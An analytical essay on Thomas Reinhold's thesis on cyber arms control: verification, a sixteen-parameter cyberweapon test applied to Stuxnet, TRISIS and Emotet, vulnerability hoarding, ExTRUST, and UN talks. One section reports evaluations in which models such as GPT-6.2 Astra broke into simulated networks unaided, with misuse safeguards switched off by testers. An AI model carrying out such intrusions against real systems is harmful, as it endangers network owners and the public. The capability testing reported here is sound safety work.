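# Thomas Reinhold's doctoral thesis on arms control for cyberspace

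## What the thesis asks and how it was put together

*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023) is the doctoral thesis of Thomas Reinhold, a German computer scientist. It is about arms control for the software states use to attack one another's computers. Reinhold wrote it at PEASEC, a peace and security research group in the computer science department of the Technical University of Darmstadt, and defended it there on 15 September 2023. Springer Vieweg published it as a 361-page book under the same title in April 2024.

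Many governments began to treat computer networks as a military domain after 2010, when analysts discovered Stuxnet, a program that American and Israeli services had built to sabotage an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. By 2013, according to a UN survey that Reinhold cites, at least 47 states ran military cyber programmes, ten of them with a nominally offensive purpose. No arms control treaty limits what such programmes may build or keep. Reinhold works on the technical tools that a treaty would need, rather than drafting one. These are chiefly a test for whether a piece of software is a weapon, a system for rival states to compare their secret stocks of software flaws, and a way for a state to show that it took no part in an attack.

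### Arms control and verification

Arms control means restraints that states agree to place on the making, holding, spread or use of weapons. It need not involve disarmament. Two rivals may agree on a ceiling above what either now owns, because a known ceiling eases each side's fear of a hidden build-up by the other. The usual aims are to make war less likely, limit the damage if it comes, and spend less on weapons.

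States conclude arms control agreements with governments they distrust, so much of the negotiation concerns verification, meaning how each party checks that the others comply. One of Reinhold's examples is the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which lets a state fly over another party's territory on defined routes and take photographs, radar images and infrared images of military installations and stocks. Its analysts can then compare the images with what the other party has declared. The method works because tanks have a size and a location, and because building large numbers of them takes time.

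A treaty can exist without verification, but it is weaker for it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no effective means of checking compliance, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an annex that prescribes how inspectors carry out visits and collect, handle and analyse samples, and a standing organisation in The Hague to do the work. Reinhold wants something closer to the chemical model for cyberspace, which is difficult because nearly everything in that model depends on there being a physical substance.

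### What makes software different

Reinhold names several features of cyberspace that block the transfer of older methods.

Code is not a physical object, so an aerial camera cannot photograph it. Producing it doesn't require a plant that inspectors could visit; one expert told Reinhold's co-author that a laptop is enough. Code is also easy to copy, so a limit of one hundred copies of a program would not restrain a state the way a limit of one hundred missiles does. Deleting a program in front of inspectors proves very little, since the state may have another copy on a backup drive or in a country outside the treaty.

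Computer technology is also dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. An office and an army can use the same computer or USB stick. Even knowledge of a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break into or disrupt a system, is needed both to repair the flaw and to exploit it. Offence and defence are hard to separate for a similar reason. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe could single out heavy weapons suited to attack, but a state that gives up research into methods of intrusion also gives up part of its ability to defend itself. Finally, responsibility is unclear because attackers can hide their path through the internet, and a treaty is less effective when nobody can tell who broke it.

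Some of these obstacles are more serious than others. Chemicals are dual-use goods too, and negotiators found a way to deal with that. One of the interviewed experts pointed out that covert chemical attacks also raise the question of who was behind them. The obstacles without a good precedent are the first two: cyberweapons are not physical objects, and they can be copied for free. Both undermine counting, on which most verification depends.

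Reinhold cites Burgers and Robinson (2018) and Perkovich and Levite (2017) as experts who consider arms control in cyberspace impractical or impossible. He replies that people designed cyberspace and keep redesigning it, whereas the physics of a missile's flight is fixed. Engineers can change how a network records its traffic, for example, or how a database describes a flaw.

The sceptical view has persisted since the thesis, even in a review of the book. Jilavyan and Mkrtchyan (2024) reviewed the Springer edition in Yerevan University's political science bulletin, under the title *Reinhold, Thomas. 2024. Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*. In their abstract, they describe the weapon test and the reduction of stockpiles as important but hold that arms control over cyberweapons is "simply impossible" in reality, the opposite of Reinhold's conclusion. They also replace his term "non-involvement",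 which means showing that one did not take part in an attack, with "non-interference", which means promising to stay out of other people's conflicts. The abstract is of little help in judging his technical proposals.

### The gap, the questions and a deliberate limit

Reinhold claims that earlier research came mostly from political science and dealt with security policy without examining hardware and software, so it produced no measures that anyone could apply. He says, for example, that scholars had defined cyberweapons by the damage they do or by the attacker's intent, neither of which an inspector can know beforehand. He adds that some governments had procedures for deciding which vulnerabilities to keep secret, but nobody had proposed a method for several states to reduce their stocks together, and that a falsely accused state had no technical means of clearing itself.

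Reinhold qualifies the claim with "as far as it is possible to judge", and rightly, since he mentions technical attempts at a definition by Hatch (2018) and by Maathuis and colleagues (2016). He says they analyse too shallowly what sets malicious software apart from other weapons. Some technical work therefore existed, but on his evidence negotiators still lacked a worked-out procedure they could use.

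The main research question asks how one can develop measures to de-escalate conflicts between states in cyberspace and to control cyberweapons. Three sub-questions divide the labour:

1. Which characteristics of cyberspace make it hard to carry over verification procedures from nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, and why?
2. Which dangers from state hacking, from the militarisation of cyberspace and from new technology could arms control and de-escalation address?
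3. Which existing procedures from other parts of computer science could serve as such measures, and with what technical parameters, requirements and limits?

The main question of the thesis is a "how" question, so it assumes that arms control measures for cyberspace are possible. A sceptic would want that settled first. Reinhold tries to settle it by building examples, which can show that a mechanism works as designed but not that states would accept it.

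He also limits the measures to the computer systems of institutions that the state directly controls and that are likely to operate in foreign networks, which in practice means the armed forces and the intelligence services. This limit is meant to protect civil liberty. Verification in cyberspace involves recording and inspecting network traffic, and a state that did this across its whole territory in the name of peace would have built a system for unlawful surveillance. Reinhold acknowledges that the limit leaves out criminal gangs, volunteer hackers and private contractors, who can own the same tools.

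### Twelve papers and their authors

The thesis is cumulative, meaning Reinhold assembled it from work already published or accepted for publication. An introductory synopsis of about forty pages connects twelve papers from 2018 to 2023, chosen from 41 that he had written or co-written. The twelve papers fall into three parts: concepts (A), threats (B) and measures (C).

| Part and chapter | Subject | Year | Main method | Co-authors | Review |
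|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 6 | Cyberwar and cyberpeace | 2019 | Literature analysis | Reuter | Textbook chapter |
| A, 7 | Russia's war against Ukraine | 2023 | Analysis of literature and public reports | Reuter | Peer review |
| A, 8 | Arms control and cyberspace | 2019 | Literature analysis | Reuter | Textbook chapter |
| A, 9 | Obstacles to cyber arms control | 2023 | Expert interviews | Pleil, Reuter | Peer review |
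| B, 10 | A test for cyberweapons | 2021 | Assessment model with example cases | Reuter | Peer review |
| B, 11 | Tracing Russian operations | 2018 | Case studies | Herpig | Peer review |
| B, 12 | Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 2018 | Game theory and a case study | Schulze | Peer review |
| B, 13 | Undersea cables | 2022 | Network analysis | Franken, Reichert, Reuter | Peer review |
| B, 14 | Artificial intelligence in cyberweapons | 2022 | Literature analysis | Reuter | Blind review |
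| C, 15 | Showing non-involvement in an attack | 2023 | System design | Reuter | Peer review |
| C, 16 | Comparing secret stocks (ExTRUST) | 2023 | Cryptographic design and prototypes | Kühn, Günther, Schneider, Reuter | Peer review |
| C, 17 | Verification in cyberspace | 2019 | Literature analysis and technical concepts | Reuter | Textbook chapter |

Eight papers went through ordinary peer review. Chapter 14 had a blind review, but for a volume that Reinhold co-edited. The remaining three come from a textbook edited by Christian Reuter, his supervisor. Two of these provide definitions and history, which are reasonable to publish in a textbook. The third, chapter 17, matters more because it contains the general argument that verification in cyberspace is feasible. It is also among the oldest pieces in the collection.

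Each paper comes with a statement of who did what. Reinhold wrote seven of the twelve, with Reuter helping sharpen the argument and structure. Contributions to the other five are more mixed. Helene Pleil, then at a Berlin management school, conducted and coded the expert interviews and drafted much of the text; Reinhold designed the study, supervised it and wrote most of the final discussion from her draft. Sven Herpig contributed the part on intelligence sources to the paper on Russian operations. Matthias Schulze contributed the game theory to chapter 12, and Reinhold applied it to the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Reinhold came up with the idea for the cable study and developed the method, while Jonas Franken compiled the data, ran the analysis and drafted most of the chapter.

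The division of work matters most in chapter 16, the technically strongest of the proposals. Philipp Kühn devised the scheme for identifying vulnerabilities and programmed a first prototype. The cryptographers Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider developed and evaluated the second version, which uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Reinhold set the requirements and assessed the result's value for arms control. He describes himself as leading author throughout, although chapters 11, 12 and 13 appeared with a co-author's name first.

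Reuter, who co-wrote ten of the papers, was also first examiner, and Schneider was one of the oral examiners, as PEASEC reported after the defence. Scrutiny from people who were not co-authors came mainly from the journals' reviewers and the second examiner, Volker Roth of the Free University of Berlin.

### What the experts thought

In *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) asked whether experts see the same obstacles that the literature describes. Pleil held ten online interviews in December 2021 and January 2022 with experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, some of them researchers and others involved in policy. She used a loose guideline to keep the interviews comparable while leaving room for follow-up questions. She sorted the anonymised transcripts under 13 headings taken from the literature and six more that she added as she worked.

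The experts mostly named the same obstacles as the literature. More than half raised the lack of a definition, and one denied that cyberweapons exist at all, arguing that there are only vulnerabilities and scripts, which sometimes cause physical harm when combined. Others pointed to dual use, or to the private companies that own most of the infrastructure and would have to take part in any checks. The recurring worry about verification was that a state would have to open its own defences to foreign inspectors to prove it holds no forbidden tools, and the inspectors might learn its weak points.

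The experts gave more weight to politics than the literature did. Much of that literature dates from 2001 to 2016. Geers, for example, argued in 2010 that fear of terrorists might be enough to bring states together. The experts of 2021 were more pessimistic, because they thought states were still learning what hacking could do for them and would not give up an advantage before they knew its size, especially if they expected rivals to cheat.

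The guideline also covered the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a chemical weapon by the purpose for which someone holds a substance. Pleil and Reinhold left most of that comparison to a second project, but their recommendation is broadly similar. Neither the experts nor the literature gave them hope for controls on the technology itself, so Reinhold and colleagues advise states to prohibit certain uses and effects, and to set up an independent mechanism for establishing who carried out an attack. They consider identifying attackers feasible because investigators now do it regularly, which many thought impossible ten years earlier.

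This fits poorly with the next chapter, which proposes to classify cyberweapons by their technical features. Reinhold addresses the conflict in his synopsis, suggesting that specialists in security policy sometimes misjudge what is feasible because they know too little about the technology. Most of the interviewees did have a background in political science, and events have confirmed his view on tracing attacks. But the fear of exposing one's defences to an inspector is a political objection, and better technical knowledge might well strengthen it.

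Ten interviews cannot settle the matter. All the experts came from the global North, and no second person checked the coding. Some of the literature the study compared with the interviews overlapped with them, so agreement between the two is partly circular, a risk the authors acknowledge. The interview guide in the annex opens with questions about human control over autonomous weapons, apparently from another project, which makes it hard to reconstruct what Pleil asked. The study is useful for identifying the objections, but it gives little evidence of how widely experts hold them.

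### Ukraine and the undersea cables

The interviews also took place just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which gave Reinhold and Reuter a first chance to compare theories of cyberwar with an open war. Russia began with a carefully prepared attack on the KA-SAT satellite network, then relied chiefly on conventional force. From public reports, they conclude that hacking is unlikely to replace troops. Earlier theories had not accounted for the volume of activity by volunteers and other non-state groups on both sides, whom an agreement between states reaches only indirectly.

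In the cable study, Franken, Reinhold and their co-authors modelled the world's undersea communication cables as a network. They found 43 territories at increased risk of losing their connection, 15 of which lacked even one sufficient backup cable. Poorer territories tended to have less redundancy. Another 126 territories looked safe from natural causes such as earthquakes, but a coordinated attack on several cables could still put them at risk.

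### The UN talks in 2026

States would need a forum in which to negotiate any of Reinhold's measures. In 2023 the interview study called for turning the UN's existing discussions into binding rules, "as unrealistic as this may sound". On 11 July 2025 a UN working group adopted its final report by consensus and agreed to create such a forum, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes as the first permanent UN mechanism on the subject. But the norms of state conduct discussed in the report remain voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD's summary.

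States disagree mainly about whether to go further. Russia, Iran and their allies used the working group to press for a new binding treaty, Global Partners Digital (2025) reported, while many other states wanted to confirm that existing international law applies and to work out how. The states that wanted a treaty did not get negotiations on one. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* counts that as progress, on the grounds that states have already agreed that the law applies and should now settle the details. That work is going slowly. By October 2026, only 37 states had published a position on the question, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*.

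An older disagreement about what needs protecting underlies the quarrel. Reinhold notes that Western proposals have usually concerned networks and infrastructure, while a 2011 proposal by Russia, China and others stressed a state's right to regulate the information that flows through them, which could include censorship. Those who call for a binding treaty may therefore not want the kind of arms control he has in mind.

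The new Global Mechanism held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026 under Egriselda López of El Salvador. Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* lists its five standing subjects: threats, norms, international law, confidence building and help for states with weaker capacities. The list does not include inspections or limits on weapons, and confidence building is closest to Reinhold's concerns. In July, delegates named undersea cables, state proxies and commercial intrusion tools among their chief worries, and argued over objections that kept some outside organisations from taking part, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Russia again asked for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS,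 a Russian association that attended an online meeting beforehand. Two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on the capacities to protect it, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026).

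## Deciding what counts as a cyberweapon before it is used

An agreement that limits what states build, hold or sell has to describe the items it covers in a way that officials can apply before those items are used. In export licensing for other goods, officials compare a product's technical details with thresholds in a treaty or law. States have agreed on no such description for malicious software. In chapter 10 of the thesis, Reinhold and Reuter (2021) try to supply one.

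### Intent, effect and the parts of a program

In an influential 2012 proposal, Rid and McBurney distinguished weapons from other malicious software by the attacker's purpose and deliberate choice of target, leaving technical details aside. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct the purpose after an attack, although speculation and political interests are likely to bias their conclusions. Before a program has been used, an official examining it may have only its owner's word about its purpose.

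The best-known definition by effect comes from the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which independent researchers wrote for a NATO-linked centre in Estonia. It defines a cyberweapon as a means of warfare that by its design, use or intended use can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. Reinhold objects that an inspector cannot apply such definitions before a weapon is used. That is too strong for the Manual's wording, since a program can have a destructive design before anyone runs it. Lawyers already make such judgements. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked legal example from the same centre, a state reviews its own new malware in peacetime, well before it might deploy it. But a foreign inspector cannot question the programmers as that state can, and the definition includes no procedure for working out from the software what it could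 do.

One existing rule applies before a program is used. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their control list. They defined this as programs that evade monitoring or defeat protective measures to extract data or change how other software runs. This definition covers tools for espionage as well as tools for wrecking machinery, so the rule does not single out weapons.

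*PrEP* came closer by classifying malicious software by its three components: a propagation method that carries the program to its target, exploits that use vulnerabilities to get past defences, and a payload that produces the intended effect. Herr counts the software as a cyberweapon if its payload is designed for destructive physical or digital effects. An inspector could look for each component. But Herr does not explain how to measure what a payload can do, and judging what it was designed for again depends on the attacker's aims.

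### Sixteen parameters and seven indicators

Reinhold and Reuter follow a weapon from development to use and list sixteen features that an assessor could check along the way.

| Stage | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Production and storage | P1: durable, modular design. P2: code tailored to a selected target and its vulnerabilities. P3: quality control in dedicated test facilities. P4: a way to combine an existing payload with up-to-date exploits. P5: secure storage against accidental release |
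| Readiness | P6: means of reaching the target through intermediate systems and defences. P7: ability to stay hidden for a long time and act later. P8: development towards strategic goals, including future conflicts |
| Deployment | P9: human steering of the spread and the payload. P10: a "kill switch" or similar way to stop both at once. P11: ability to recognise and spare unrelated systems |
| Direct impact | P12: the defender's time to react and options. P13: reliability, accuracy and containment. P14: separation from any host system |
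| Overall results | P15: risk that others learn from the program. P16: duration, reach and precision of the effects, including harm to the user |

The assessor answers each question with yes, no, partially or unknown, since the documents will probably be incomplete. The answers feed into seven indicators, ordered roughly by the steps of an attack.

| Indicator | What the assessor judges | Parameters |
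|---|---|---|
| Means of propagation | Targeted and tailored, or random | P6, P8, P10 |
| Autonomy | Under human control, or following built-in rules | P7, P8, P9, P10, P14 |
| Controllability | A person triggers and can stop the payload, or "fire and forget" | P3, P5, P9, P13 |
| Required infrastructure | Extent of supporting servers and communication channels | P1, P7, P8, P14 |
| Quality of penetration | How rare the vulnerabilities and exploits are | P1, P2, P4, P12 |
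| Direct payload effect | Type and degree of the maximum programmed impact | P2, P4, P6, P12, P16 |
| Unintended effects | Testing, and handling of unexpected situations | P3, P5, P9, P10, P11, P13, P15, P16 |

The assessor places the program on each scale, considers how many answers are "yes" or "partially" and how they are distributed, and then makes a judgement rather than calculating a score. Reinhold and Reuter intend the procedure for export control authorities, such as Germany's BAFA or the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. These authorities can require companies applying for a licence to hand over documentation, samples of source code or the finished program. Until a treaty sets a common threshold, each state would probably choose its own.

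The first indicator, means of propagation, places a program on a scale from random to targeted. The assessor asks whether the program can get through intermediate systems to its target (P6), whether its makers developed it for strategic goals (P8), and whether someone can halt it (P10). For Stuxnet, the answers are yes, partially and yes. It spread covertly from network to network, but its payload became active only where it found its target industrial equipment, which puts it near the targeted end. For Emotet, a criminal program that spread mainly through infected email attachments, the answers are partially, no and no. It belongs near the random end because its makers combined several methods of spreading to reach as many machines as possible and built in no kill switch.

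Even this short exercise leaves room for dispute. The table of results has a "yes" for Stuxnet's kill switch, but according to a note elsewhere in the same table, Stuxnet had no dedicated kill switch, only a faulty mechanism meant to stop it spreading after a certain date. An analyst quoted by Reinhold and Reuter found nothing in the program that could disable the malicious code on infected controllers. P8 also concerns strategic goals, which are a matter of intent.

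### What the three test cases can establish

Reinhold and Reuter tried the procedure on three programs, using published technical reports in place of the files that an authority would have.

They judged Stuxnet a cyberweapon. It used several zero-day exploits, which rely on vulnerabilities the software's maker does not yet know about, and it compared the controllers it found with a stored description of one plant's equipment. An early version could close valves at the enrichment plant and build up dangerous pressure, and a later version changed the speed of the centrifuges.

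They reached the same conclusion about TRISIS, also called TRITON, which investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its operators apparently installed it by hand. It could manipulate the safety system that responds when the plant enters a dangerous state, so people could have been hurt if the industrial process had failed at the same time.

Reinhold and Reuter judged that Emotet was not a weapon and compared it to "digital vandalism". It used no zero-day exploits and was not tailored to any one system, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. US authorities nevertheless ranked it among the most costly and destructive malicious programs, and one infection reportedly made hardware overheat.

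Reinhold and Reuter chose the three programs based on public opinion, which held two to be probable weapons and one a probable non-weapon, and all three verdicts match that opinion. They describe the exercise as an illustration and leave systematic validation to later work. The reports are a further weakness. Reinhold and Reuter say they used only technical facts that an authority could have had before the programs were used, but the analysts who established those facts already knew where the programs had been found. Herr and Armbrust use a more useful design in *Milware Identification and Implications of State Authored Malicious Software*. They compare the functions of samples from state and non-state authors to find out which features depend on who made them. A state-made program is not necessarily a weapon, but this kind of comparison can reveal features that fail to separate the groups.

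The published answers also give little guidance on where the threshold should be. There are 32 for each program, because many parameters count towards several indicators. Stuxnet has 21 answers of "yes" and 9 of "partially", TRISIS/TRITON has 26 and 2, and Emotet has 2 and 13. Almost any cut-off between Emotet and the other two would give the same three verdicts. A "yes" also doesn't always point towards a weapon. For example, TRISIS/TRITON gets "no" for the defender's time to react, which makes it more dangerous. Some answers change with the indicator. Stuxnet's reliability and containment (P13) gets "yes" under controllability but "partially" under unintended effects. P16, on the reach and precision of the effects, is missing from the direct payload effect in all three cases.

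Reinhold and Reuter make the final decision using a slightly modified version of the Tallinn Manual's threshold, which requires a cyberweapon to have the technical capability to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. This does not explain their verdict on Emotet, since they accept that it could cause damage. Their verdict depends instead on the lack of a selected target and of close human control, neither of which is part of the threshold.

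NotPetya is a harder case. It spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused large commercial losses in other countries, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for it. Reinhold and Reuter think it presumably also falls outside their category, because its makers built it to spread by itself and do as much damage as possible. Yet under the laws of war, a weapon that cannot distinguish military from civilian targets should be prohibited for that reason. The legal question in the CCDCOE scenario is whether this makes malware unlawful if it may spread through civilian systems on the way to its target. A treaty that relied on Reinhold and Reuter's category could restrain a state that tests its tools carefully and confines them to one plant, but not a state that releases something uncontrollable. Negotiators would need a separate rule for indiscriminate programs.

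### Regulating behaviour instead

One of the experts in the interview study rejected the whole approach. This expert argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention penalises what people do with an instrument, not the instrument itself, and that cyberspace likewise needs "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". Such a rule would not go out of date whenever the tools change. It would also avoid the dual-use problem, since defenders could keep the software that attackers misuse. Another expert thought an agreement on acceptable targets was realistic.

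The interview study recommended much the same. ESMT Berlin (2024), Pleil's business school, publicised it under a headline calling for sanctions on the use of cyberweapons rather than on the weapons themselves.

Reinhold replies that definitions by intent or effect are valuable for political debates about how states should behave, but that preventive arms control needs a method that works before a weapon is used. He adds that a small, limited gain in security is better than none. The first point is largely sound, because a ban on attacking hospitals needs no definition of a cyberweapon, while an export licence or a limit on holdings does. However, a rule about behaviour depends on finding out who carried out an attack.

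The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both a rule about purposes and lists of chemicals graded by how dangerous they are. Arms control for software could likewise combine a rule about purposes with a technical test, although an answer of "partially" on such a test is far less exact than a chemical formula.

The expert's view is strongest on a state's own arsenal. Export officials review what companies want to sell abroad, but intelligence services do not apply for a licence to use their own tools, so no export official would ever have reviewed Stuxnet. Reinhold and Reuter say that the legal powers and political will their test requires are "given" in arms control. That is largely true for exports, but for military stocks those powers and that will depend on the agreement that the test is supposed to make possible.

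### What the thesis expected of artificial intelligence

In chapter 14, Reinhold and Reuter (2022) consider how artificial intelligence might affect cyberweapons. They call the two "natural siblings". Both consist of code and require similar skills, and programmers can build a complete artificial environment for training and testing AI systems that will be used in networks.

They expected the need for speed to push defenders towards autonomy. Defenders have more and more data to process and less time to respond, so they will hand decisions to software, and automated defences may eventually block automated attacks without human involvement. An early sign was MonsterMind, a programme backed by the US National Security Agency and disclosed by Edward Snowden.

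Opaque AI models make automated cyber defence riskier. An operator often cannot reconstruct why a model recommended an action and may know nothing about its training data. Methods that explain a decision as the system makes it are of little use when the response has to be almost instant. Two states on the brink of war might be unable to explain to each other what their own systems had just done. An automated defence could also attribute an attack to the wrong country, and an attacker who obtained a copy of its model could practise deceiving it.

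The same chapter suggests ways AI could help arms control. A trained system could recognise modified copies of known weapon code, which a search for exact matches would miss. It could also look for anomalies in the information that states exchange to build confidence. The most ambitious idea is a sealed classifier into which inspectors would feed a program. They would learn only whether the program is a weapon, so the owner would give away little else. A cryptographic checksum, a number that changes if anyone alters the software, would show that nobody had tampered with the classifier.

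This last proposal fits badly with chapter 10, where Reinhold and Reuter say that their test gives no binary answers and leaves the threshold to political judgement. Someone would have to settle the disputed cases before training the classifier. The proposal also treats the opacity they warn about as an advantage. A state that received an adverse verdict would get no explanation it could contest, and might well reject the result.

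### AI systems that attack networks themselves

Much of the chapter treats AI as a component that is trained for a specific situation and added to a cyber tool or a defence. By the end of 2026, general-purpose models could carry out long attacks by themselves. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed even the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April 2026.

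GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the model because the testers had switched off its safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a member of the public could do to a well-guarded company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

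*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, also reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on tests of complete attacks, from planning to recovery after a failed step, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests on real software and hardware, neither model solved a challenge at the highest of four difficulty levels.

These results create a problem for chapter 10, because an assessor may not learn enough from reading code when a general-purpose model supplies the capability. Reinhold and Reuter do not address this problem. They came close in 2022, when they wrote that nobody can separate civilian from military AI systems without relying on what the owner declares, but they did not apply the point to their own sixteen parameters.

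Suppose an export authority received a model like GPT-6.2 Astra for review. The model contains no code tailored to a selected target (P2), and its makers did not develop it for a military plan (P8). It can find a way through intermediate systems (P6), and a person can direct it (P9). By these criteria it might look more like Emotet than Stuxnet, even though it can work out an attack on a particular network once someone directs it to. Much of the attack code would not exist until the attack was under way. Inspecting the model would help little, because what it has learned is spread across a vast set of numbers, with no separate section for the exploit or the payload.

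The alternative is to measure what the system can do, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Such a test meets Reinhold's main requirement because it comes before any attack and does not require guessing anyone's intent. But the result depends on the test conditions, and a high score does not make the system a weapon, since people also use it for ordinary work.

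Control over access is also uncertain, because a licensing authority can do little about a model that is already in circulation. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and in 2025 their cyber abilities were six to ten months behind those of the leading models. The AI Security Institute later found a smaller gap, though it could not say whether open-weight models would match the sharp gains of 2026.

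Reading code would still be useful for assessing tools prepared in advance, especially those meant for physical sabotage. Stuxnet's valve-closing payload depended on detailed knowledge of one enrichment plant, and an AI system's ability to break into a simulated corporate network is not evidence that it could produce something similar.

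## Counting and reducing secret stocks of software vulnerabilities

Arms treaties often limit the number of weapons, but software can be copied freely, so negotiators need to count something other than copies. Reinhold took up this problem in "Counting Cyber Weapons", a short paper that he left out of the thesis. It appeared in the conference volume *Science Peace Security ’19*, edited by Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2019).

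In the paper, Reinhold asks for technical features that inspectors can measure, but he does not propose a unit for counting, despite the title. The slides for his talk, *Counting Cyber Weapons*, contain an early version of the indicators in his weapon test and a list of measurements for whole facilities, such as power consumption. His most useful remark for counting is that most malicious tools rely on the same "base material", which is knowledge of vulnerabilities and the exploits that use them.

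It is better to count vulnerabilities than programs, because copying an exploit does not create a second vulnerability, and once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, every copy of the exploit fails on updated computers. Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, likewise treats disclosure to the maker as one of the most practical forms of cyber disarmament. He adds that a state's strength also depends on its people, tools, infrastructure and organisation. Even if every state disclosed all the vulnerabilities it held, attackers could still trick employees or exploit badly configured systems. The number of vulnerabilities a state holds is therefore a poor measure of its power, though reducing that number would make computers safer.

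### Why states hoard

In chapter 12, Schulze and Reinhold (2018) describe hoarding as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Here a state cooperates by telling the software's maker about a vulnerability. Higher numbers are better, and state A's payoff comes first.

| | B discloses | B hoards |
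|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| **A hoards** | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

A does better by hoarding whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B discloses, and 1 instead of 0 if B hoards. The same holds for B, so both hoard and get 1 each. Other users of the software are also at risk, because criminals may find the same unfixed flaw.

The numbers only rank the outcomes, and Schulze and Reinhold assume the ranking. This ranking suits a general policy better than a decision about a single flaw. If A discloses a flaw that B has also kept secret, the software's maker fixes it and B loses it too, so B does not get its payoff of 3. B gains from A's openness only through flaws that A does not know about.

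Their main example is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017. The NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft had released a fix in March. In May a program called WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to infect about 230,000 computers in more than 150 countries. Hospitals in Britain cancelled thousands of appointments and operations. One estimate put the losses at up to $4 billion. NotPetya used the same vulnerability a month later.

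The case is good evidence that a state cannot count on keeping a vulnerability secret. It is weaker evidence of how much disclosure helps, because WannaCry spread two months after the fix came out. Many computer owners had not installed it, and Microsoft publicly released a fix for the outdated Windows XP only after the outbreak. Earlier disclosure would have given owners more time, but some would still not have installed the fix.

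### Ways out of the dilemma

Schulze and Reinhold suggest several ways to change the payoffs:

- States could form clubs that share vulnerabilities and warn members before outsiders.
- A binding deadline could limit how long a state may keep a vulnerability secret.
- Software makers could pay larger rewards, known as bug bounties. Apple then offered at most $200,000 for a certain type of exploit, while a commercial broker paid up to $1.5 million.
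- States and companies could jointly buy up the vulnerabilities on the market. One study suggested this would cost large IT companies less than they lose to cybercrime.
- A state whose stock has been stolen could have a duty to warn the makers.

The duty to warn is the least demanding, since a state whose secret has been stolen no longer has exclusive use of it. The NSA gave such a warning without a treaty. A deadline is harder to enforce because outsiders cannot tell when a state found a flaw. Clubs might not reduce stocks at all. In the 2019 conference volume edited by Reuter and colleagues, Schulze sketches an international body that would decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities its members submit. One option would let members keep a flaw for their exclusive use, including in attacks. He concedes that states are reluctant to share their best vulnerabilities even with close allies.

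Some governments already weigh these interests on their own through a vulnerability equities process, an internal procedure in which officials compare the benefit of a fix with the value of continued secrecy. Benincasa describes such processes in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The Dutch rule is "disclose, unless", with exceptions for national security and law enforcement, but individual decisions remain classified. The European Union has no common process because it has no authority over its members' intelligence services. Since 11 September 2026, however, it has required manufacturers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products.

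### How ExTRUST compares secret lists

Officials in a national process have to guess whether a rival knows the same flaw. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) designed a system, *ExTRUST*, that could check this. They assume that states know a withheld vulnerability also endangers their own computers, and that a flaw is worth less to a state once another state knows it, because the other state may already have protected itself. A public fix would protect everyone and take the tool away from both states. ExTRUST therefore identifies vulnerabilities that appear in at least two stocks and keeps the rest secret.

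Two states can find a match only if they describe the flaw identically. The identifier has three parts: the class of weakness from a standard catalogue of programming errors, the affected platform in a standard notation, and the name of the function (a block of code) that contains the flaw. A cryptographic hash function turns the identifier into a fixed-length string. The same identifier always produces the same string, and nobody can calculate the identifier from the string.

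The team built the system twice. The table gives their own verdicts on the two versions.

| Requirement | Blockchain prototype | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|
| States can add vulnerabilities | Conditionally | Yes |
| Any state can check for matches alone at any time | Yes | No |
| The system reports a match | Yes | Yes |
| The system can grow, and states can join or leave | Yes | Yes |
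| No central authority runs it | Yes | Yes |
| Entries remain confidential | No | Yes |
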